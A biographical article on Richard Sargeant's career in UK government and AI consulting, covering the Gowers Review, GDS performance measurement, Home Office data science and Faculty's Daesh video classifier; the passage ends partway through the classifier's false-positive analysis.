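# The career of Richard Sargeant in UK government and artificial intelligence

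## Policy work in government and at Google before 2011

Richard Sargeant is a British management consultant and former civil servant who works on the use of data and artificial intelligence (AI) in large organisations. He was a founding member of the Government Digital Service (GDS), the Cabinet Office unit that builds and sets standards for online public services, and later an executive at the London AI company Faculty. In November 2021 he joined Boston Consulting Group, where he is a managing director and partner. Before 2011 he worked mostly in policy. He wrote about happiness for the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit, worked on copyright at the Treasury and headed public policy for Google in the UK.

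The order of these posts comes mainly from two short profiles, both titled *Richard Sargeant*. One is from Boston Consulting Group, and the other is from the Centre for Science and Policy, a University of Cambridge centre that brings officials and academics together. Neither gives a date earlier than 2014. Other documents date some of the earlier posts to within a year or so, and the rest remain undated.

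| Dates | Post | What fixes the dates |
|---|---|---|
| No date in any source | Student at Cambridge; co-founder of Engineers Without Borders UK | Nothing |
| Around December 2002 | Prime Minister's Strategy Unit | A discussion paper that credits him |
| 2005 to 2006 | Policy adviser, HM Treasury | The Gowers Review ran from December 2005 to December 2006 |
| No date in any source | UK head of public policy, Google | Nothing firm; possibly over by December 2009 |
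| No date in any source | A year with the Government of Sierra Leone | Nothing |
| No date in any source | Leader of the Electricity Market Reform programme, Department of Energy and Climate Change | The department existed from 2008 to 2016 |
| From 2011 | Founding member, GDS | The creation of GDS |
| Before Faculty; neither profile has exact dates | Director of Digital and Data Transformation, Home Office | The order of his posts |
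| 2016 to 2021 | Executive, Faculty | Boston Consulting Group's profile |
| From November 2018 | Board member, Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the government's advisory body on data and AI | The appointment of the board |
| From November 2021 | Boston Consulting Group | Both profiles |

The civil service is the permanent, politically neutral staff that advises ministers and carries out their decisions. HM Treasury is the finance and economics ministry, which sets tax policy and controls other departments' spending. The Cabinet Office supports the prime minister and coordinates work across departments. The Home Office runs immigration and passports and oversees policing and counter-terrorism.

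### Cambridge and Engineers Without Borders UK

Sargeant studied Social and Political Sciences at Cambridge, according to the Centre for Science and Policy. A 2019 conference biography, O'Reilly's *Richard Sargeant*, lists the subjects covered as political philosophy, economics and social psychology. While a student he co-founded Engineers Without Borders UK, a charity that involves engineers in international development. The profile does not include the founding date or details of his share of the work.

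### The Prime Minister's Strategy Unit

Sargeant's earliest datable government post was in the Strategy Unit, a Cabinet Office team that worked on longer-term policy questions for Tony Blair's government. The unit came out of a merger between the Performance and Innovation Unit and the Forward Strategy Unit, as openDemocracy's editors explain in their introduction to an essay by Geoff Mulgan, who headed the first of the two. While there, Sargeant produced papers on innovation and happiness, and unpublished work on education and healthcare, according to the Centre for Science and Policy.

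The happiness paper is *Life Satisfaction: The State of Knowledge and Implications for Government*, a discussion paper. The World Database of Happiness, a research catalogue in Rotterdam, lists it as Donovan, Halpern and Sargeant (2003). David Halpern was the unit's chief analyst for most of this period. At least one later academic paper cites only Donovan and Halpern, which may mean that Sargeant contributed less. The unit released the paper over Christmas 2002, but some catalogues date it to 2003.

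The paper begins by observing that societies pursue several ends at once. Its opening passage, which Miller reproduces in *Satisfaction is all you need*, lists freedom, justice, human development, order and equality, and points to countries that have formally stated such goals. Bhutan, for example, has a stated goal of Gross National Happiness. The paper treats life satisfaction as one such end and introduces research on what determines it. It reviews survey evidence on how content people say they are and how the answers differ between countries, then the demographic, social, economic and political factors associated with higher or lower scores, and finally what a government might do with this knowledge.

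Later researchers drew on the paper to treat life satisfaction as a common measure for comparing policies. A job scheme and a mental health service produce results in different units, so a minister cannot easily compare them. If surveys show how far unemployment or illness lowers life satisfaction, officials can estimate each programme's benefit on a single scale and rank them. Whether survey answers can justify such rankings depends partly on how one understands life satisfaction.

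In March 2003, Lord Patten, a Conservative peer, raised such a question when he asked ministers whether they had adopted a policy definition of the term. They had not, and in a reply printed in Hansard's *HL Deb 31 March 2003 vol 646 cc109-10WA* (2003), Lord Macdonald of Tradeston described the paper as a synthesis of data and research and "not a statement of government policy". He added that it reviewed the approaches in the literature without adopting a preferred definition. The paper is therefore evidence of what Sargeant worked on in his Strategy Unit years, but only weak evidence of the government's views at the time.

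His credit on innovation is harder to confirm. The unit's paper that best matches the description is *Innovation in the Public Sector*, a working paper from October, but its title page lists only Mulgan and Albury (2003). Sargeant may have contributed without a credit, or the profile may refer to another paper, so the ideas in this one cannot be attributed to him. Mulgan and Albury defined innovation as "new ideas that work" and argued that it should be a core activity of public services. They wanted departments to test prototypes before spreading them, and suggested cutting the number of central targets to give staff room to experiment.

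### The Gowers Review of Intellectual Property

In December 2005 the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, asked Andrew Gowers, who had just left as editor of the *Financial Times*, to lead an independent review of intellectual property. *Gowers review on intellectual property*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, notes that Gowers was to report to the Chancellor, the trade and industry secretary and the culture secretary.

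Gowers signed the review, and its conclusions are his. Sargeant worked on it as an official, and the Centre for Science and Policy describes him as a Treasury policy adviser "running" the review. In his foreword to HM Treasury's *The Gowers Review* (2006), Gowers thanks a team of seven, listing Sargeant first and the other six alphabetically. This order suggests a senior role and is consistent with his having headed the secretariat, but it does not show which chapters he drafted or whether he agreed with them.

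Ministers asked Gowers to examine how government awarded intellectual property rights and supported their users; how well businesses coped with the cost and complexity of licensing, litigation and enforcement; and whether the law, including its provisions for "fair use" by citizens, suited the digital environment. A call for evidence in spring 2006 drew more than 500 responses. Gowers concluded that the system broadly worked and needed no radical overhaul, and made 54 recommendations. Some favoured rights holders, such as equal penalties for online and physical infringement, while others favoured users, such as a right to copy music from a purchased CD to an MP3 player.

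He was blunter than the report when he spoke to Becky Hogge, calling intellectual property "a priesthood on the one hand and a lobbyists' playground on the other". The blog post *Andrew Gowers interview* excerpts their conversation.

The most contested question was how long copyright in sound recordings should last. This copyright, which is separate from the one in the composition, then expired after 50 years. Hits of the 1950s were about to lose protection, and supporters of a longer term wanted 70 or 95 years. Gowers recommended that the European Commission keep the term at 50 years (Recommendation 3) and that policy makers never change the term or scope of protection retrospectively (Recommendation 4).

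Copyright is meant to encourage new work, and the main argument against a longer term for future recordings was that income that might arrive 50 years later hardly affects a decision to record today. Dave Rowntree, the drummer of Blur, told the review that he had never heard of a band deciding against recording a song because the copyright term was too short. Most recordings earn their money in the first ten years. Under an older American system that required owners to renew their rights, they did so for only about 13 per cent of the works registered between 1923 and 1942. An automatic extension would also cover works whose owners would not have renewed. Of American recordings published between 1890 and 1964, rights holders had reissued 14 per cent on average and other parties 22 per cent. A study that Gowers commissioned from Cambridge's Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Law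 estimated the net loss to society from extension at about £155 million.

The incentive argument does not apply to existing recordings, since no reward can induce someone to make a record that already exists. Gowers also treated copyright as a bargain between creators and the public, and a later extension would change its terms at the public's expense. The accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that a 45-year retrospective extension would be worth at most £163 million to the industry in present value, a rise of 1.9 per cent in revenue from existing recordings. They also found no statistically significant difference in price between recordings in and out of copyright, and inferred that consumers would lose nothing.

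Gowers rejected that inference because the sample was small and came from large retailers, and because few popular recordings had left copyright, so competition had had little chance to lower prices. The Cambridge researchers put the cost to consumers at £240 million to £480 million. Gowers based his answer on economic theory and the market for classic books, because good price data for recordings did not yet exist. This is the least secure step in the argument, but the point about incentives does not depend on it.

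Ministers followed Gowers's advice on copyright term for about two years. In July 2008 the European Commission proposed a term of 95 years, in part to give performers a decent income during their lifetimes, according to Turin's Nexa Center. On 1 December 2008 the culture secretary, Andy Burnham, announced British support for 70 years. The digital rights network EDRi reported the change, and its conflict with Gowers's advice, in *UK Government now in favour of the extension of the copyright term* (2008). In the Open Rights Group's *Copyright the Future* (2009), campaigners accused ministers of "reneging" on an evidence-based position. In an article published in April 2009, the legal scholar Monseau (2009) still treated opposition to an extension as British policy and contrasted it with the Commission's plan. That month the European Parliament voted for 70 years, which Carey, in *European Developments*,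 describes as a compromise. The EU adopted the directive in 2011, and Britain applied it in 2013.

The parts of the package meant to benefit users also progressed slowly. *Gowers Review Consultation* (2008), a notice from the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), reported that the Intellectual Property Office was consulting on the new copyright exceptions in January 2008. The government had still not introduced a private copying right by 2011, when a second review, by Ian Hargreaves, recommended one again. A commentator for SCL asked why ministers would act this time when they had not acted after the Gowers Review.

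### Head of public policy at Google

Sargeant moved at some point from copyright policy to Google, a company with a large stake in it. The Centre for Science and Policy lists his post there as UK head of public policy. Someone in that job represents the company to ministers, officials and Parliament on laws that affect its business. The duties of two people who did similar work suggest its range. Sarah Hunter ran the UK team and led the company's work on internet policy issues, according to Challenge Works' *Sarah Hunter*. Katie O'Donovan's duties as a public policy manager included economic policy, Brexit and young people's behaviour online, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Katie O'Donovan*.

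A post that Hunter signed for Google (2009) as UK Policy Manager in December 2009 is the best example of the job in practice and the only clue to when Sargeant left it. The post attacked Clause 17 of the Digital Economy Bill, which would have let a minister amend copyright law to curb online infringement without a new Act of Parliament. Google, Yahoo, Facebook and eBay had written to the government in protest. Hunter argued that ministers would have to examine the online behaviour of every British internet user to judge whether infringement was serious enough to use the power. If Hunter took over from Sargeant, he had left by December 2009, but her title differs from his and the two may have overlapped.

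No public statement by Sargeant from his time at Google has come to light, and nobody has tied him by name to the company's 2009 campaign for copyright reform. In January of that year, Google called on Britain to adopt an American-style fair use rule, as Geist noted in *Google Calls for UK Adoption of Fair Use* (2009). Fair use is a flexible allowance for reusing material without permission, whereas British law has a fixed list of exceptions. Gowers had proposed additions to that list, so Google was asking for considerably more than his review had. Google repeated the request in 2011, according to The Next Web's *Google calls for the UK to adopt American-style copyright laws* (2011), but Hargreaves declined to recommend it.

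### Sierra Leone and Electricity Market Reform

Sargeant also spent a year working for the Government of Sierra Leone. The Centre for Science and Policy mentions this alongside his work at Google but gives no date, job title or ministry, so it is unclear when in his career that year fell.

According to Boston Consulting Group, Sargeant also led the Electricity Market Reform programme at the Department of Energy and Climate Change, a post that his Cambridge profile omits. The dates are uncertain. The department opened its consultation on the reform in December 2010. Sargeant was at GDS from its beginnings in 2011 and was still there when Cambridge elected him to a policy fellowship that began in 2014. He therefore held the energy post either just before GDS or between GDS and Faculty, which he joined in 2016. The earlier period is more likely because the later one also includes his time at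 the Home Office.

The reform changed how power stations in Great Britain earn their money. Its main instrument, which the Energy Act 2013 put into law, is the contract for difference. A wind farm or nuclear plant agrees a fixed "strike price" for its electricity with a government-owned company. If the strike price is £100 per megawatt-hour and the market price is £60, the company pays the generator the £40 difference; if the market price rises to £130, the generator pays back £30. Consumers cover the cost through their bills. Because the contracts remove most of the risk of falling prices, investors can borrow more cheaply. A second instrument, the capacity market, pays power stations to be available when supply is tight, at rates that auctions have set since 2014. The government also set a minimum price on generators' carbon emissions and capped emissions from new fossil-fuel plants at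 a level that ruled out new coal stations without carbon capture.

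## Measuring public services at the Government Digital Service

GDS grew out of a review of Directgov, which in 2010 was the government's main public website. Martha Lane Fox, the UK Digital Champion, sent her conclusions in a letter that October to Francis Maude, the Minister for the Cabinet Office. *A GDS Story 2010* traces the unit's creation to that letter. She wanted government to save money by moving its dealings with the public online. The Cabinet Office's *Digital by default proposed for government services* gives her estimate of the gross saving as more than £1.3 billion a year if 30 per cent of contacts moved and £2.2 billion if half did. Maude (2010), in *Francis Maude's reply to Martha Lane Fox's letter*, wrote that he was minded to accept her proposals in full and had asked officials to recruit an executive director.

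The unit took shape over about a year. Chris Chant, a civil servant, ran it on an interim basis. A team to build a prototype government website started with four members in January 2011. More joined from February, and work on the prototype began in March. In May the Cabinet Office announced Mike Bracken, previously of Guardian News and Media, as executive director. The press release *Government Digital Service opens for business* (2011) dates the unit's creation to August and describes the unit as a merger of six existing parts of government. It officially opened in December.

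Sargeant worked under Bracken, who led GDS. The Centre for Science and Policy calls Sargeant a "founding member", which most likely means that he joined while the unit was still assembling its staff. No source gives his start date. Government Digital Service's *A GDS Story 2011* names some twenty people who joined that year, but not Sargeant. Early staff use founding titles loosely. The Centre for Public Impact's *Tom Loosemore* credits Loosemore, a deputy director, with founding GDS, while Bracken's own website, *Mike Bracken*, calls Bracken its founder. No official page calls Sargeant a "founding director", and the phrase is best read as "early senior manager", since Bracken was the unit's head.

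His rank is also unclear. Sargeant's *Data Driven Delivery* (2012), his first post on the GDS blog, gives his title as Director of Performance and Delivery. The government's *Action 13 case study* (2014) lists him as Deputy Director in March 2014, and the Centre for Science and Policy lists him as Director when Cambridge elected him to his fellowship. He may have been a deputy director by civil service grade and used "director" as a working title, but nothing confirms this.

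### Counting transactions

Sargeant's team measured how well public services performed, and began by identifying them. In July 2012 GDS published a list of more than 1,000 central and local government services, with the number of transactions people completed with each one every year. Sargeant defined a transaction broadly, as any dealing in which someone shares information, requests a service, buys goods, asks permission or pays money. The services handled about 1.5 billion transactions a year. Central government ran 650 of them, and the busiest tenth of these, about 65, handled 97 per cent of central government's transactions. A department could therefore affect most of the public's dealings with it by improving a few large services.

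Stefan Czerniawski, a civil servant at the Department for Work and Pensions, welcomed the list but warned against trusting its totals. Sargeant had presented it as the first of its kind, but Czerniawski recalled an official count in 1999 that had reached 566 million transactions. Volumes had plainly not almost tripled since then, so the two counts must have included different things. Officials abandoned the earlier count in 2000, partly, as he remembered it, because new cattle registration rules would have made every movement of a cow a transaction.

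Czerniawski also objected that transactions are unequal. Taking ten minutes off every benefit claim might help people more than abolishing car tax discs, but only the abolition would reduce the number of transactions. He thought the time people spend on dealings they would rather avoid was closer to what mattered.

### What a transaction costs

In January 2013 GDS added the cost per transaction for 44 of the largest services. Together they handled more than a billion transactions a year for just over £2 billion, or roughly £2 each, according to the press release *Government publishes costs of transactional services for the first time* (2013). The cheapest was a Stamp Duty Reserve Tax return, at 5p. A claim under the Single Payment Scheme, which subsidised farmers, cost £727. Officials cautioned that expensive services are not necessarily inefficient. A passport application cost £64.68 because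 staff had to check the applicant's identity and print a secure document, whereas processing an online declaration that a car was off the road cost 47p.

A comparison within a single service avoids this problem. In the Government Digital Service's *Government transaction costs* (2013), Sargeant gave the cost of booking a driving test as £6.62 by post, £4.11 by telephone and £0.22 online. A postal booking cost 30 times as much as an online one, and a telephone booking almost 19 times as much. On these figures, moving 100,000 telephone bookings online would save £389,000.

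The saving would probably come more slowly than that. If the £4.11 includes a share of a call centre's rent and salaries, those costs continue until the department shrinks the centre. Alan Rider, a reader of the GDS blog, had similarly said of the 2012 list that savings might not come until departments closed their other channels.

The ratios closely match those in the government's *Digital Efficiency Report* (2012), which supplied the financial case for the programme. The report found that, for some services, a digital transaction cost about a twentieth as much as one by telephone and a thirtieth as much as one by post. It estimated that central government and its users could save £1.7 billion to £1.8 billion a year if services reached 82 per cent digital take-up. The estimate excluded the cost of building the new services.

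Another reader, Stephan Engberg, complained under Sargeant's post, "You are measuring costs - not value creation." He feared that centralised systems would become less flexible and fit people's needs less well. A commenter, Josh W, replied that only a naive user of the data would look at cost alone, and suggested adding the time people spend on each transaction. Josh W defended collecting the figures, but Engberg's complaint still applies to anyone who treats a falling cost as proof of a better service, because a department can cut its cost per transaction by answering fewer telephone calls.

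### Four measures and a rule to enforce them

GDS did not rely on cost alone. It required every new or redesigned service to record four measures:

- cost per transaction;
- digital take-up;
- user satisfaction, which GDS collected through a survey at the end of an online service;
- completion rate, the share of people who start a transaction and finish it.

Sargeant's colleague Clifford Sheppard explained the choice of measures in the Government Digital Service's *Beating performance anxiety* (2013). Managers needed to improve users' experience, reduce running costs and move people online, and the measures had to be simple and easy to collect.

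Graham Hill commented that the measures mostly served the supplier. A department could raise take-up by making the telephone or paper route harder to use, and a high completion rate would not show whether people had found the process tolerable. Sheppard answered that the four measures were a common core for comparing services over time, and that managers could add others. He agreed that some measures suit some services badly. Speed, for instance, is a poor test of an application for lasting power of attorney, which people should consider carefully.

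Even take-up required a judgement about what to count. Sheppard, replying to a reader of Government Digital Service's *Latest data on government transactions* (2013), confirmed that GDS counted a passport application as digital even though the applicant still had to sign a form and send photographs. The rule was that a significant part of the transaction had to take place online. Take-up could therefore rise while a department still paid people to handle paper.

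The Service Standard gave GDS a way to make departments collect the data. Sargeant described the trial of its 26 criteria in *Getting up to Standard* (Government Digital Service, 2013). GDS would assess a service when its team applied for a GOV.UK address, for approval to spend more on development or for permission to launch a public trial version. This gave departments a reason to cooperate. By June 2013 assessors had examined 13 services in seven departments. An experienced product manager led each session, with a technical specialist and an analyst. Sessions took a couple of hours at most.

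Sargeant expected most services to miss some of the criteria that year, because GDS had deliberately made them difficult to meet. He also found the trial useful for identifying obstacles across whole departments, such as difficulty publishing code or testing early designs on users. The standard took full effect in April 2014, and GDS had run 27 more assessments by September, according to the Government Digital Service's *Service standard* (2014).

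To meet the standard as a live service, the stage after alpha and beta, a service also had to connect to the Performance Platform and its dashboards. Sargeant announced this in the Government Digital Service's *The Performance Platform* (2014) and added that GDS was working with managers to keep the rule from becoming a "tick-box requirement".

### Whether moving online cut costs

On 2 April 2014, Sargeant reported in the Government Digital Service's *Digital marches on* that the average cost per transaction had fallen by 7 per cent, or 10 per cent after inflation. Digital take-up had risen from 64.89 per cent in July to September 2012 to 73.52 per cent a year later. He thought the trend supported the view in the *Digital Efficiency Report* that digital services are far cheaper, and wrote that small falls in cost "equate to hundreds of millions of pounds in savings".

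| Twelve months covered | Average cost per transaction | Months shared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| April 2011 to March 2012 | £5.007 | None |
| January to December 2012 | £5.048 | 3 |
| April 2012 to March 2013 | £4.988 | 9 |
| July 2012 to June 2013 | £4.936 | 9 |
| October 2012 to September 2013 | £4.653 | 9 |

The figures support the size of his claim. The fall from £5.007 to £4.653 per transaction is 35.4p, or £531 million across 1.5 billion transactions. The 1.5 billion is questionable, because the 2012 and 2013 publications reached that total only by including local government and put central government at little more than a billion. With a billion transactions, the saving is £354 million, still in the hundreds of millions.

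Of central government's 771 services, 138 supplied cost data and 371 supplied take-up data. The 138 services that supplied cost data handled 94 per cent of all transactions, and GDS weighted both averages by the size of each service, so the missing small services could hardly have changed the result. GDS estimated missing values within a service's data by drawing a straight line between the known ones.

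A change in the weights can also lower the average without any service becoming cheaper. Suppose one service handles 100 transactions at £10 each and another handles 100 at £1 each. The average is £5.50. If the cheaper service doubles its volume, the average falls to £4, although total spending rises from £1,100 to £1,200. Unless GDS held its weights fixed, part of the 35.4p could reflect a similar change in the mix of transactions.

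The fall was less even than Sargeant's word "steadily" suggests. Average cost first rose, and 28.3p of the 35.4p fall came between the last two periods. Those periods share nine months, so that drop comes entirely from replacing July to September 2012 with the same months of 2013. If volumes were even through the year, the average transaction must have cost about £1.13 less in the later quarter than in the earlier one, a drop of more than a fifth. A sudden change in one or two large services, or in how departments reported their costs, would explain this more easily than a gradual move online. The comparison between the first and last periods is sound because they do not overlap, but the five figures are much weaker evidence of a trend than figures for five separate years would be.

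Take-up rose by 8.63 percentage points, which Sargeant rounded to "9%". For that rise to explain the entire fall in cost, each transaction that moved online would have had to save about £4.10. This is close to the £3.89 difference in cost between booking a driving test by telephone and booking it online, so his explanation is plausible in scale. But the two averages cover different groups of services and different dates, and departments were cutting their budgets throughout, which would have lowered costs anyway. A better test would compare services where take-up rose with those where it did not. Sargeant noted that many services, especially small ones, still had little or no digital take-up, so he had the material for such a comparison, but he did not report one.

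The savings also leave out the cost of building the services. In 2015 GDS reviewed its "exemplars", 25 large services it had helped departments to redesign, and compared ten years of expected benefits with development costs. The expected benefits exceeded the costs for 12 services and fell short for 10. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, disclosed these results in 2017, and Computer Weekly's *Can GDS avoid becoming just another Whitehall silo?* quotes the passage.

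### The case for publishing unflattering figures

Sargeant wanted officials to use the figures as well as collect them. "You wouldn't buy a car without a dashboard," he told the interviewer for the *Action 13 case study*. He complained that civil servants received enormous quantities of data, and his team hired designers to pick out what mattered. The team also worked on getting online services to gather the data automatically, so that analysts would no longer have to type it into spreadsheets.

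In *Walking the talk in New York*, Sargeant (2013) described a visit to the city's data analytics team, which combined records from different agencies to help fight fires, reduce crime and administer child support. He was intrigued to find fewer than a dozen data scientists, who used old technology and spent most of their time obtaining and cleaning data. "No pretty dashboards here," he wrote. He also praised their care with sensitive information, since the team often saw only aggregated results, not individual citizens' records. This is the only passage about the privacy of personal data in his six GDS posts.

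By April 2014 the Performance Platform had about a dozen detailed dashboards, and Sargeant was inviting managers across government to join. He described a civil service in which staff compiled reports of 60 pages or more by hand and bad news travelled slowly. He acknowledged that some managers would hesitate to put "unvarnished facts" in public, but urged them to be brave. He argued that managers who learned of a problem quickly could still fix it, and that the figures would often be good, in which case publishing them was an effective way to show that a service was well run. He also expected few people outside government to look, because public service performance was "a minority interest sport" and the novelty of open data had worn off.

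These arguments work for a nervous manager but are less convincing as a case for openness. A manager can learn of a problem just as quickly from a private dashboard as from a public one, and a public dashboard puts little pressure on a department to improve if hardly anyone looks at it. Publication makes the most difference when journalists, auditors or MPs look at the dashboard.

### The Performance Platform after 2014

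On 13 May 2014 GDS released 83 dashboards on the platform, more than in the whole of the previous year (Government Digital Service, *Releasing all the things*, 2014). Of these, 82 gave an overview of services with more than 750,000 transactions a year, and one covered patent renewals. The release began the platform's merger with the Transactions Explorer, because managers had complained about having to look in two places for their data. Sargeant later left for the Home Office.

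The number of services on the platform kept rising, but the data was incomplete and sometimes out of date. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2017) counted 802 services, of which only 118 published a cost per transaction, 20 fewer than Sargeant had used three years earlier. Some figures were a year old. The report also criticised GDS more widely for lacking a clear role. An internal GDS review in 2015 had found the platform's purpose unclear, but it did have outside users, including Trendall (2017), who used the dashboards in *HMRC tops central government digital league table* to compare digital take-up in nine departments.

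GDS closed the platform on 15 March 2021, when it covered 777 services. In *Final performance*, Trendall (2021) found a mixture of current and stale data. The latest volume and take-up figures for vehicle tax checks, the most used service, were from 2017, but other measures on the site were still published weekly or monthly. The charts had disappeared after several weeks of "maintenance" in late 2019, leaving only text. The site's introduction still included a reassurance to managers, in nearly the same words Sargeant had used in 2014, that open data was no longer a novelty.

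GDS apparently closed it to make departments responsible for publishing their own figures on data.gov.uk, the government's general site for open data. Gavin Freeguard, a consultant and former programme director at the Institute for Government think tank, acknowledged that some of the data was old. But he called the closure "not great from a transparency perspective", even if it proved temporary, and asked who would now make departments follow a common standard.

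The Service Standard still requires central government services to publish the mandatory measures, according to *Define what success looks like and publish performance data* (2019), but cost data remains scarce. In September 2025 the National Audit Office blamed outdated technology, weak incentives, unclear guidance and the lack of anyone in charge of a whole service, according to PublicTechnology's *Great services drive had limited progress, NAO report finds* (2025). MPs on the Public Accounts Committee concluded in UK Parliament's *Government services* that departments were neither required nor sufficiently encouraged to work out what individual services cost.

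The measures have lasted better than the platform. Australia's digital agency adopted the same four, as GovNews' *Public sector performance measured on DTA site* reported. A later British scheme used completion rates, satisfaction and cost to serve to identify "great" services, according to Civil Service World's *Drive to create 'great' government services will measure usability and efficiency*.

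### The 2026 plan for the Service Standard

GDS is now reworking the standard that Sargeant helped to introduce, which has since shrunk from 26 criteria to 14. Two of its officials, Emily Ball and Nia Williams, set out the plan in *Evolving the Service Standard for the future of public services* (July 2026). They still regard the standard as a successful baseline but found that teams associate it with passing an assessment at set stages rather than with improving a live service. It is also hard to apply to services that span several organisations or combine online and offline steps.

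They want organisations to demonstrate good practice every day, with more practical help from GDS and standards that change as evidence accumulates. The new version will cover the non-digital parts of a service, such as customer support through other channels. It should also show leaders more clearly how widely departments have adopted it.

Some people who go through assessments also want more flexible criteria. Matthew Dodd said that assessors apply the same tests to a specialist service with 200 or 300 business users as to one for the general public, which adds cost and delay. GDS replied that business users were within the scope of the work. The plan was at an early stage, and GDS intended to test it with other public bodies and draw up a timetable over the following months.

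## From the Home Office to the AI company Faculty

Sargeant's title at the Home Office was Director for Digital and Data Transformation. The official source for it is *So much more than digital* (Driskell, 2016), a blog post of 13 June 2016 by Norman Driskell, the department's chief digital officer. The post places Sargeant in the Transformation Directorate. Boston Consulting Group's profile gives nearly the same title, and conference biographies shorten it to "director of transformation".

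Driskell, not Sargeant, was Chief Digital and Data Officer on 31 March 2016, according to a staff list from the Home Office (2016). *Home Office brings digital and technology operations under one roof* (Hill, 2016) reports that on 18 July the department merged its digital and technology units under Sarah Wilkinson, previously its chief technology officer. Driskell had left by the time UKAuthority reported the merger. It is unknown whether the merger affected Sargeant's post.

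Most of his dates are missing here too. He was still at GDS in April 2014. In August 2015 its new head, Foreshew-Cain (2015), announced in *Keep calm and carry on* who would run its digital work, including the Performance Platform, and which senior colleagues were leaving. Sargeant is in neither group, so the announcement doesn't show when he moved to the Home Office. The only firm date is that of Driskell's post, June 2016, and Sargeant joined Faculty the same year. He therefore spent less than three years at the Home Office, possibly much less.

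Driskell's post is also the best evidence of what the job involved. The two men gave a joint keynote speech to officials from several departments on how the Home Office had to change as threats evolved and more people moved between countries. The four "pillars" of their plan were digital, data, demand management and people. They also wanted a consistent message about the programme, because staff were weary of reorganisation.

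The Centre for Science and Policy describes a wider remit, saying that Sargeant led a team working across government on "a modern digital architecture" for public services. The phrase usually means systems and data that many services share instead of each building its own. Neither account names a specific system that his team delivered.

### The Home Office's machine learning team

Sargeant's 2018 O'Reilly conference biography says that during this period he oversaw the creation of the UK government's "second-most advanced" in-house capability in machine learning, and the 2019 version repeats the claim. Machine learning is a way of writing software that finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a programmer has written. Neither biography explains who ranked the departments, what test they used, or which department came first.

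His connection with the team is also unclear. According to the Home Office staff list, a deputy director who reported to Driskell was responsible for the department's data analytics programme in March 2016. Sargeant may have overseen the programme from the Transformation Directorate or taken it over later that year.

Aimee Murphy, a data scientist in the Home Office's Data Analytics Competency Centre, described the team's work in Civil Service Quarterly's *Data in the life of... Aimee Murphy* (2017). The team included business analysts, developers and user researchers as well as data scientists. It built models to sort applications, and it looked for patterns in the behaviour of traffickers and their victims to help investigators find cases of modern slavery. Murphy would not explain the method in detail and gave no figures for its results.

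A second project was "assurance scoring", which Andrew Goodman, a Home Office programme director, explained in Civil Service Quarterly's *Data analytics for more efficient services and better lives* (2017). Analysts looked for combinations of characteristics typical of applications that staff had repeatedly found to be genuine. They turned these into rules that sorted new applications by risk and sent each to staff with the right expertise. The department was exploring the idea for passports, which most applicants are entitled to. Goodman thought it could save staff time and spare low-risk applicants an interview or extra paperwork, which he considered a benefit for privacy.

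That gain goes to applicants the rules classify as low risk. Someone with an unusual but honest application still faces the full checks, and possibly closer ones. The method also repeats the mistakes of earlier staff. If they regularly missed one kind of fraud, the rules will treat its features as signs of a good application.

By November 2019 the Home Office was advertising for someone to lead 30 data scientists, which it called the largest centralised team of its kind in central government. Trendall (2019), in *Home Office recruits for £75k head for ‘largest data science team’*, reported that the team ran six to ten projects at a time, including a machine learning tool to classify visa applications by risk. This makes it plausible that the department was among the leaders in 2016. But a large team isn't necessarily a sophisticated one, and this team had had three years to grow since Sargeant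 left.

### Faculty and its business

Marc Warner, Angie Ma and Andy Brookes founded Faculty in 2014 as the Advanced Skills Initiative, a fellowship that prepared people with PhDs for jobs in data science. It was trading as ASI Data Science when Sargeant joined and was renamed Faculty in February 2019.

The fellowship took 20 people three times a year and placed each of them with an organisation for eight weeks. About a tenth of Britain's PhDs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics applied, according to Centre for Public Impact's *Data detectives*. Its author worked at the company and had been a founding director of GDS, which fits Sargeant. One local authority had been searching for rogue landlords by tracing names through separate registers by hand. A fellow automated the search and made it 600 times faster. The authority liked the program enough to extend it to all its fraud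 detection, though the article does not say how often it matched the wrong people.

These placements probably helped the company win government work. They were increasingly with central and local government, and the company learned from them what problems officials had. The partner organisations also hired every fellow, so former fellows were working for potential clients.

Consulting soon outgrew the fellowship. Within two years of its founding, the company had more than 50 employees and sold software, training and advice, according to Warner's biography in O'Reilly's *Fireside chat with Marc Warner and Louis Barson*. Its clients included EasyJet, Siemens, the NHS and the UK government. Much of the work was mundane, such as helping an airline waste fewer sandwiches. Clients usually owned the models Faculty built for them, but the company kept the right to reuse some of the underlying code.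 In 2020 Warner said the private sector made up about 80 per cent of the business.

Sargeant was chief commercial officer in April 2018, when he was due to teach a two-day course at an O'Reilly conference, and still held the post in 2019. A chief commercial officer normally runs sales and client relations. Boston Consulting Group's profile instead lists him as chief operating officer, who runs day-to-day operations, from 2016 to 2021. He most likely changed roles after 2019 and the profile gives only the later title, but no source dates the change.

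### Detecting terrorist propaganda

Faculty's best-known project for the Home Office was a program to recognise videos by Daesh, also known as Islamic State. The department paid £600,000 for it and announced it on 13 February 2018. No published account describes Sargeant as working on it, although he had moved from the department to the company less than two years before. His colleague John Gibson answered journalists' questions.

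Such a program is a classifier, meaning that it sorts things into categories, in this case propaganda and everything else. Developers give it labelled videos of both kinds, and it adjusts itself until it can tell them apart by features of the picture and sound. It then scores each new video and flags those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more propaganda but also flags more videos that are not propaganda.

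The developers trained the tool on more than 1,000 Daesh videos, according to the Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*. Gibson told Channel 4 News, in *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists*, that they had deliberately focused on official and near-official videos, which the Home Office considered most important. The tool might therefore miss supporters' homemade videos.

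Large companies already had their own systems, so the Home Office offered the program to smaller sites such as Vimeo and pCloud. It had counted more than 400 platforms that Daesh supporters used in 2017. Speed also mattered because a third of links to new propaganda appeared within an hour of its release.

The department said that the program detected 94 per cent of Daesh propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy", and that only 50 videos in a random million would need human review. The Home Office and the company later admitted to Channel 4 News that the second claim was wrong. The 50 were only the false positives, innocent videos flagged by mistake. Reviewers would also have to watch every correctly flagged video, because they could not tell in advance which flags were correct.

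A flag is more likely to be correct when propaganda makes up a larger share of uploads. The table applies the published rates to a million uploads.

| Daesh videos in a million uploads | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | About 9 | 50 | 16% |
| 100 | 94 | 50 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 940 | 50 | 95% |

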